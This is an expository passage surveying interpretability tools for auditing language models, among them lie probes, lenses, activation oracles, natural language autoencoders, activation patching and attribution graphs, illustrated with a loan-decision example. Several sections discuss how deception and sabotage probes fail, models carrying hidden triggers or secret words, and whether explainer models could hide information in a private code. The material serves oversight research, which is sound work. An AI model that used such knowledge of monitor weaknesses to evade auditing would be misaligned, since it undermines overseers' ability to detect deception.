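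Research on lie detection shows how common that second fault is. A lie probe reads activations while a model answers a question, and scores the answer as honest or false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. Each model was asked about 100 questions for each of 15 roles, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. It answered each question correctly as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the role.

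In this basic version, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same role prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives results for Llama as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

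| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
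| True and false statements, some after an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores near zero are more informative than scores near 0.5 would be, because they suggest that the first four probes largely track whether the model followed its instructions, which usually goes together with honesty. The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues built to separate the two. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising given its training data, but that data did not include the roles.

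Other such links probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt. The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count falsehoods told in a role as lies, and an auditor who did not would judge some of the failures differently.

Probes that detect one kind of lie well often fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one of them scored about 0.28 on other kinds. Training on every kind at once worked well on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance.

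Even perfect transfer can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, and the probe detected lies about other subjects without error. But every lie followed a prompt that opened by proposing a game of fiction, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the prompt format rather than the lying.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. It used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced the labels and controlled for length. It reports that the resulting probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model does not put into words. However, only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and most of the settings are simpler than real use. After testing such a probe on loan files with known false answers, a lender could reasonably use it to choose which files to review.

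### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe answers one question, which the auditor has to choose in advance. A lens needs no labels, because it borrows the model's own method of turning vectors into tokens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes the oldest version, the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a vector h from a middle layer as if it were the final one:

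logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The output is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The logit lens works only if the middle layer uses the same directions as the final layer. Suppose the final layer stores "approve" along (1, 0) and "deny" along (0, 1), and the remaining layers rotate every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise. If the middle-layer vector is (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "approve" first, although the model will output "deny". The assumption is reasonable in late layers, where the vectors change little before the output, but less so in earlier ones.

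The 2023 tuned lens corrects the mismatch by fitting a linear map and a constant for each layer, so that the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, it would learn the 90-degree turn. But a map fitted to final predictions can learn shortcuts. If most files with late payments end in refusal, the tuned lens could turn a trace of late payments into "deny". The auditor would see the decision, which they already knew, and miss the late payments.

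*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, where the tuned lens tended to skip that step and show the output.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, published in July 2026, measures the map instead of fitting it to predictions. Imagine nudging the vector at one position in a middle layer and recording how the final-layer vectors move, both at that position and at all later ones. For very small nudges, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the response. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

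J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here ℓ is the layer. In the example above, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the lens correctly ranks "deny" first. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words that the vector tends to make more likely at some point, not only as the next word. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

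The directions also influence what the model writes. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equally large "Rugby" component, and the model answered "Rugby". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit and tuned lenses are largely unsuited to interventions like this.

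From a J-lens reading, an auditor can conclude that the vector contains something that makes a certain word more likely on average over ordinary text. That average may not describe the file being audited. If a direction raises the score of "deny" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing, even though the direction changes the score in every context.

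The method is also limited in the early and final layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing for the lens to read or whether the lens fails there. In the last few layers, the readings turn into predictions of the next token.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "debt-to-income ratio" would presumably appear as fragments. The list also does not show how its words relate, so an auditor who saw "bank", "owes" and "applicant" could not tell who owes whom. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the vocabulary problem by scoring whole candidate phrases against an activation.

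The lens captures only a small part of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as sums of lens directions, typically about 25. These sums never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. That small part can still affect the model's answers. When they split the vectors for individual concepts into a lens part and a remainder, the lens part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

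Other tasks depend very little on what the lens reads. Suppressing the strongest lens directions brought accuracy on two-step reasoning questions close to zero but left multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification almost unaffected. If a model has learned to sort loan files as routinely as it sorts film reviews, the lens might show very little when the model refuses an applicant.

Outside researchers have had mixed results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some findings on an open-weight model, in work included in the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact interpretations. The GPT-2 study reports that its replication failed, possibly because the model is small;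 Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small fraction of position pairs supplies most of the signal in the average, and treats the rest as noise to filter out.

### Asking a second model

A list of tokens still needs interpretation, so several methods instead train a second language model to describe the contents of an activation in sentences. In LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, the second model answers questions about activations. Its training data comes from conversations that contain a known instruction, such as a request for a paradox about quantum mechanics. Pan and colleagues record activations from these conversations and write questions whose correct answers follow from the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they improve when first trained to reconstruct the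 text around an activation.

The question put to an oracle can suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed their scores by as much as 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An auditor who asks an oracle whether the neighbourhood counted against an applicant might likewise get a fluent story prompted by the question.

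*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers depend on the activation by comparing readers with a model that received the original text and the question but no activations. On six types of factual question, a LatentQA-style reader of Llama 3.1 8B and the text-only model were each right 64% of the time. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt without further training, was right 38% of the time. High scores on these questions therefore cannot show that a reader has found anything beyond the text.

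Li and colleagues then trained the target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food, with the food names also invented. The readers had not been trained on these facts and got every question wrong, even though the target had learned the answers. In the reverse experiment, only the reader had learned the facts, so it should have found nothing in the target's activations. The LatentQA-style reader still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most about ten possible values, so chance explains some of these answers, but probably not the higher rates. In a loan file, the reader could similarly report its own associations with a postcode, which the lender's model has not learned.

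### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published a method in May 2026 that requires neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token's starting vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
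- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one under study and adds a learned linear map.

If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

L = |h − AR(z)|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to a smaller reconstruction error more likely. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

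Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error L to the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.7 means that L is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. NLAs typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after the warm start, and the finished ones reached 0.6 to 0.8. Claude guesses the lists without access to any activation, and their style persists through the rest of training.

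The descriptions have some connection to the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half of the time.

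Compute limits how much an auditor can cover. Training for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the warm start. At 500 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token loan file would take about 500,000 tokens.

### False claims and hidden codes

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and check each one. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names and quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving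 a specific claim more weight if it recurs.

The reconstructor can help a little in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Because the reward depends only on reconstruction, the two models could also develop a private code that carries information in word choice or punctuation rather than in meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change should destroy such a code but preserve the meaning. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or compressing the description to a few sentences caused larger drops, but those edits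 also remove information. This is good evidence against a simple code in these NLAs, although longer training could still produce one.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model used only an NLA's description to answer classification questions about a text, such as its topic or tense. Another compared the description's claims with the text.

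| Model under study | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

These descriptions can be useful overall even when most details are wrong. In one example, the text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. An auditor could learn from such a description that a loan file concerned an applicant's identity, but should not rely on it for the applicant's name.

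Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The original study used larger Claude models and a different judge, so both findings may be correct for the models tested. In either case, a better reconstruction score does not indicate that the claims are more accurate.

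Training made the descriptions more specific in a useful way. Lek and colleagues tested pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge assigned to the right answer when given the matching description with the probability it assigned when given the other one. After the warm start, the probability was typically 2 to 3 times as high with the matching description. A few hundred training steps later, it was about 3 to 11 times as high.

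### Activation or guess

All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. An auditor would be more interested in a statement such as "the model regards this applicant as unreliable", but there is no ground truth to check it against. The main evidence for such a statement is the reconstruction score.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction score shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot.

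*How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced Claude's guesses in the warm start with entirely implausible statements, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as usual. This NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The readable, sensible tone of ordinary NLA descriptions therefore comes largely from the warm start.

The reward can also fail to recognise a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1, the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve is

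2 − 2|μ|,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), where the first entry stands for high or low debt and the second for a rich or poor neighbourhood. Without a description, μ is zero and the error is 2. The true statement "this is about debt" rules out the two neighbourhood vectors, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The statement earns nothing. Adding "and the debt is high" as a random guess would cost nothing on average either.

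Flow-NLA, an alternative from Lek and colleagues, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In the example, "this is about debt" would help, because noise can obscure whether the vector concerned debt or neighbourhood. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. The reward still does not measure whether a claim is true.

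Some evidence suggests that NLAs read the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The verbalizers had been built for the original models, without information about the secret words, but still named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Because the text contained the hints, a verbalizer could have produced some of these correct answers by reconstructing the text and inferring the word from the hints.

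Different methods also give different answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA and an activation oracle to the same activations and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts. Each may have picked out different true things, but an auditor who used only one would not know what the other would have found.

An NLA description is therefore best treated as a lead. If several nearby descriptions of a loan file mention the neighbourhood, the auditor has good reason to test whether it affects the decision, but not enough evidence to quote the descriptions as the model's reasons.

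### Example texts that can be checked

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, November 2026) presents a model trained to write texts that produce a given vector, instead of describing the vector. The model is called a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). A metamodel is a language model that interprets the internals of another. Euan Ong and Jiahai Feng of Anthropic advised the project.

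The metamodel receives a direction v and writes a short text x. The researchers then run the model under study on x and compute

s(v, x) = the largest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over all tokens t in x,

where hₜ(x) is the activation at token t. Training starts with pairs of vectors and the texts that produced them, and continues with reinforcement learning that uses this score as the reward. No person or second model has to judge the result. An auditor can confirm the score for any example by running the model once.

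For Qwen3.6-27B, a single attempt reached an average cosine of 0.80 with activations from new texts, and the best of 64 attempts reached 0.87. The closest match in 10 million tokens of existing text averaged 0.60. These figures use activations with the overall average subtracted, which reduces the tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also compared several reading methods on three tasks. In one, they built vectors that push a model's output towards a known concept, and a judge model had to pick the concept from ten options after seeing each method's output. In the other two, the method's output had to name something a prompt implied but did not state. For example, one prompt mentioned a telegram and a ration book, and the unstated word was "war".

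| Method | Concept behind a constructed vector | Unstated subject of a passage | Unstated step in a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| J-lens, one layer | 85.3% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of existing text | 61.4% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The NLA was clearly better at naming unstated content, although its outputs were about four times as long. Combining readings from eight layers raised the J-lens's last two scores to 15.7% and 41.3%. All the results come from one model, so the ranking may not hold for other models.

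The metamodel's gaps matter for loan files in particular, because these consist largely of tables and numbers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to activate 512 entries from a sparse autoencoder and failed for about 11% of them after eight attempts. They failed for 29% of the entries that respond to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those that respond to topics. In another test, they trained small additions to the model that changed its output after a trigger, and gave the metamodel the direction that detects the trigger. The metamodel named the trigger in 69% of samples when the trigger was a theme such as Norway, and in none when it was a three-digit number.

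The examples also tend to resemble one another. When a language model used them to describe what a sparse autoencoder entry responds to, its descriptions covered 38% of the real cases, compared with 71% when it worked from ordinary text. An auditor could conclude that a direction stands for payday loans even though it responds to every kind of debt.

A high score shows that this text produces a vector close to the one in the loan file. But even at a cosine of 0.87, the part of the vector that does not match is about half as long as the whole (√(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49), and that part could contain the applicant's neighbourhood. The check also runs only from text to vector and does not test how the vector affects the answer.

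## Methods that trace what caused an answer

Reading an applicant's neighbourhood from a vector does not show that the neighbourhood affected the decision. Three methods test whether it did by changing the part of the vector that seems to represent it. Ablation removes that part, steering makes it stronger or weaker, and activation patching replaces it with the value from another input.

The earlier applicant's final vector is (0.6, 1), where the second entry stands for neighbourhood. Model A computes the "deny" score with weights (2, 0), and model B with weights (2, 1).

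| Change to the neighbourhood entry | Vector | "Deny" score in model A | "Deny" score in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 1) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Ablation: set it to 0 | (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Steering: add 2 | (0.6, 3) | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Patching: use 0.3, from another file | (0.6, 0.3) | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Only model B's score responds to the changes.

### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers can ablate a neuron, an attention head or a direction by replacing its value, most simply with zero. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) note in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that critics consider zero somewhat arbitrary. It can misrepresent what a neuron does when the rest of the network is running. If the neighbourhood entry in model B lies between 5 and 7 for every real file, setting it to zero would lower the "deny" score by at least 5, although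 moving an applicant between neighbourhoods could never change the score by more than 2. Using the average value instead avoids this exaggeration.

Steering has a similar problem. It shows what a direction can do at the chosen strength, which may be far above anything that occurs with real files. A large effect at that strength does not establish that the direction mattered in the original run. The same steering can also have the opposite effect later in a conversation.

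### Activation patching

Patching uses values that the model itself produced. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 paper by Makelov and colleagues, describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on one input, stores a chosen component's activation, and then runs the model on a second input, replacing the component's activation with the stored one.

For example, the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should end in "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland should end in "Sacramento". The Dallas sentence is the clean run and the Oakland sentence is the corrupted run. The researcher measures the score (logit) of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run, and 2.5 in the corrupted run after patching one attention head. Then

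recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

The head's activation is enough to restore three quarters of the difference between the runs, but this does not mean the head produced three quarters of the answer. The scores of different components need not add up to 1, and a single score can be negative or greater than 1.

The score also reflects only what differs between the two sentences. Both ask for a capital, so a component that represents "capital" would score about 0, even if the model could not answer without it. This method would work well on the paired mortgage applications of Agarwal and colleagues, because the applications in each pair differ only in their census-tract data.

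### Backup components

A model may have several components that do the same job. Suppose two attention heads both pass on information about late payments. The table compares two models. One refuses if either head passes on this information, and the other refuses only if both do.

| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from a run that ends in "deny" | Still "deny" | Changes to "approve" |
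| Remove both heads from that run | Changes to "approve" | Changes to "approve" |
| Restore one head in a run that ends in "approve" | Changes to "deny" | Still "approve" |

If one attention head backs up another, an auditor who removed one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Restoring one head at a time would identify both, but it would miss heads that only work together, so it makes sense to run both tests.

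Even then, larger groups of components can compensate for one another. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. An exhaustive test is feasible only for a short list of candidate components. Ten components have 1,023 possible combinations. Adolfi and colleagues prove more generally that checking for this kind of redundancy scales well as long as the list stays small.

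### When the patch creates the effect

One vector can hold many features, so researchers often patch a single direction and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues warn that this can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the direction wrongly appears to carry information that the model uses.

Suppose that the first entry of a vector tracks the neighbourhood, but no later layer reads it. The second entry would raise the "deny" score, but it is zero for every real file. A file from a poor neighbourhood has the vector a = (1, 0) and one from a rich neighbourhood has b = (−1, 0), so this vector contributes nothing to either decision. An auditor now patches the value from a into b along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

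b + ((a − b) · v) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second entry is now 1 and the "deny" score rises. The patch itself created this connection between the neighbourhood and refusals, but the result makes it look as if the diagonal carries the neighbourhood and drives refusals. In this case the auditor could discover the mistake by replacing the whole vector, which gives (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged.

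Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. This dispute is about how to define the problem and how often it arises, so the arithmetic above holds either way. An auditor who finds an influential direction should therefore still compare it with a patch of the whole component.

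### How an attribution graph works

All of these tests require the auditor to choose a component or direction to examine. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for mapping the steps behind an answer without requiring this choice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges estimate how strongly one node influenced another on a single prompt.

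The method starts with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the feed-forward blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding a single activation. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a_ℓ and the predicted output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)  and  ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec,k→ℓ aₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ.

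JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues left out any on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

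Researchers correct the copy for a particular prompt by adding error terms, the differences between the blocks' real and predicted outputs. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model. But the error terms have no interpretation, and the graph does not show where they came from. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

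The method also freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Each source feature's direct effect on a target is then its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and the target's input is the sum of these effects. For example, a "Texas" feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin" contributes 1, and a "capital" feature with a strength of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.6, so "say Austin" receives an input of 1.6.

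Freezing attention simplifies the calculation, but it hides why the model copied information from one position rather than another. In one example, the model had to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A loan model that picks from a list of reason codes could have the same problem.

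Finally, the researchers prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. They keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

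### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. On one, which would identify the state first, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". On the other, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, which is consistent with a memorised link between the two cities.

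Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it continue with something other than a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence for an intermediate step than a probe that detects Texas would be.

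Some of the agreement between the graphs and these tests is automatic. The intervention holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

The graphs predict effects only approximately. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing that feature. One layer after a change, the responses of the replacement and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In a test on 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but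 the model answered 91.

A graph can also oversimplify the model's steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction.

By default, the graphs leave out inactive features, even though suppressing a feature can determine an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, a familiar name switches off "can't answer" features. If a loan approval depended on suppressing a "high risk" feature, the auditor would have to suspect this and add the feature to the graph, or compare the loan file with one where the feature was active.

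### Success rate and human effort

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as a biased sample, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found several parallel routes to the answer on almost every prompt, so backup components are likely to be a common problem for tests that remove one part at a time.

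A trained person could sometimes see the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. In a separate summary, Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. A loan file of 1,000 tokens would be far longer than those prompts. Each graph also explains only one output token, so explaining a written paragraph of reasons would require many graphs.

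The low success rate makes a negative result hard to use in an audit. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed it. Similarly, a graph without a "neighbourhood" feature would not clear a lender.

### Automating the search

Computing an attribution graph is already automatic, and a library that Anthropic released in May 2025 lets others do it on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

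Reading the graph is harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes running several prompts about the same concepts in different contexts and comparing which features activate. Its author had previously spent several days annotating activations by hand.

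Other methods search for a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a whole task. An algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. Many such methods treat a component as equally important at every position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) measures its importance separately by position. To compare texts of different lengths, it uses a language model to mark passages that play the same role. In loan files, this could match the income figures in two applications even if they are at different token positions.

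The units may also change. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same procedure works with neurons, although transcoders did better on all their measures in 2025. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Using the model's own neurons would remove the transcoder's errors, but the method would still not explain the frozen attention weights.

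### More than one explanation can fit

Backup components also affect automated searches. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, the algorithm removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Testing the heads in the opposite order gives a different circuit that reproduces the behaviour equally well.

Méloux and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that this is a general problem. Different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, different algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match several parts of a network equally well. Any of these explanations may be good enough to predict or control the model. But if one circuit includes the applicant's neighbourhood and another does not, a lender cannot present either as the only reason for a refusal.

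One response is a stricter standard called causal abstraction, which requires changes inside the network to have the same effects as the corresponding changes in an algorithm, such as "identify the state, then look up its capital". Researchers choose a reversible function, called an alignment map, that translates the network's vectors into the algorithm's variables. They replace one variable with its value from another input, translate the result back into vectors and run the remaining layers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

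Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this standard becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm can then match any network perfectly, under assumptions that include the following:

- Different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some vector in each layer.
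- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its vector and substitute a new vector that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

In their experiments, they trained such maps even for networks that do not solve the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm being tested first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, untrained Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. High accuracy on this test is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the algorithm.

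Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Linear maps therefore seem more informative, but they can miss information that the model stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Choosing a probe raises a similar difficulty, because a more powerful classifier can memorise the labels.

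When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy dropped to a low level. An auditor should likewise test a proposed mechanism on applicants and wordings that were not used to find it.

### How hard it is to find the best circuit

An auditor might try to avoid competing explanations by looking for the smallest circuit that produces a decision. Adolfi and colleagues analysed this search and several related ones for multilayer perceptrons, the type of network in a transformer's feed-forward blocks.

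| What the auditor wants to find | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the model's output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
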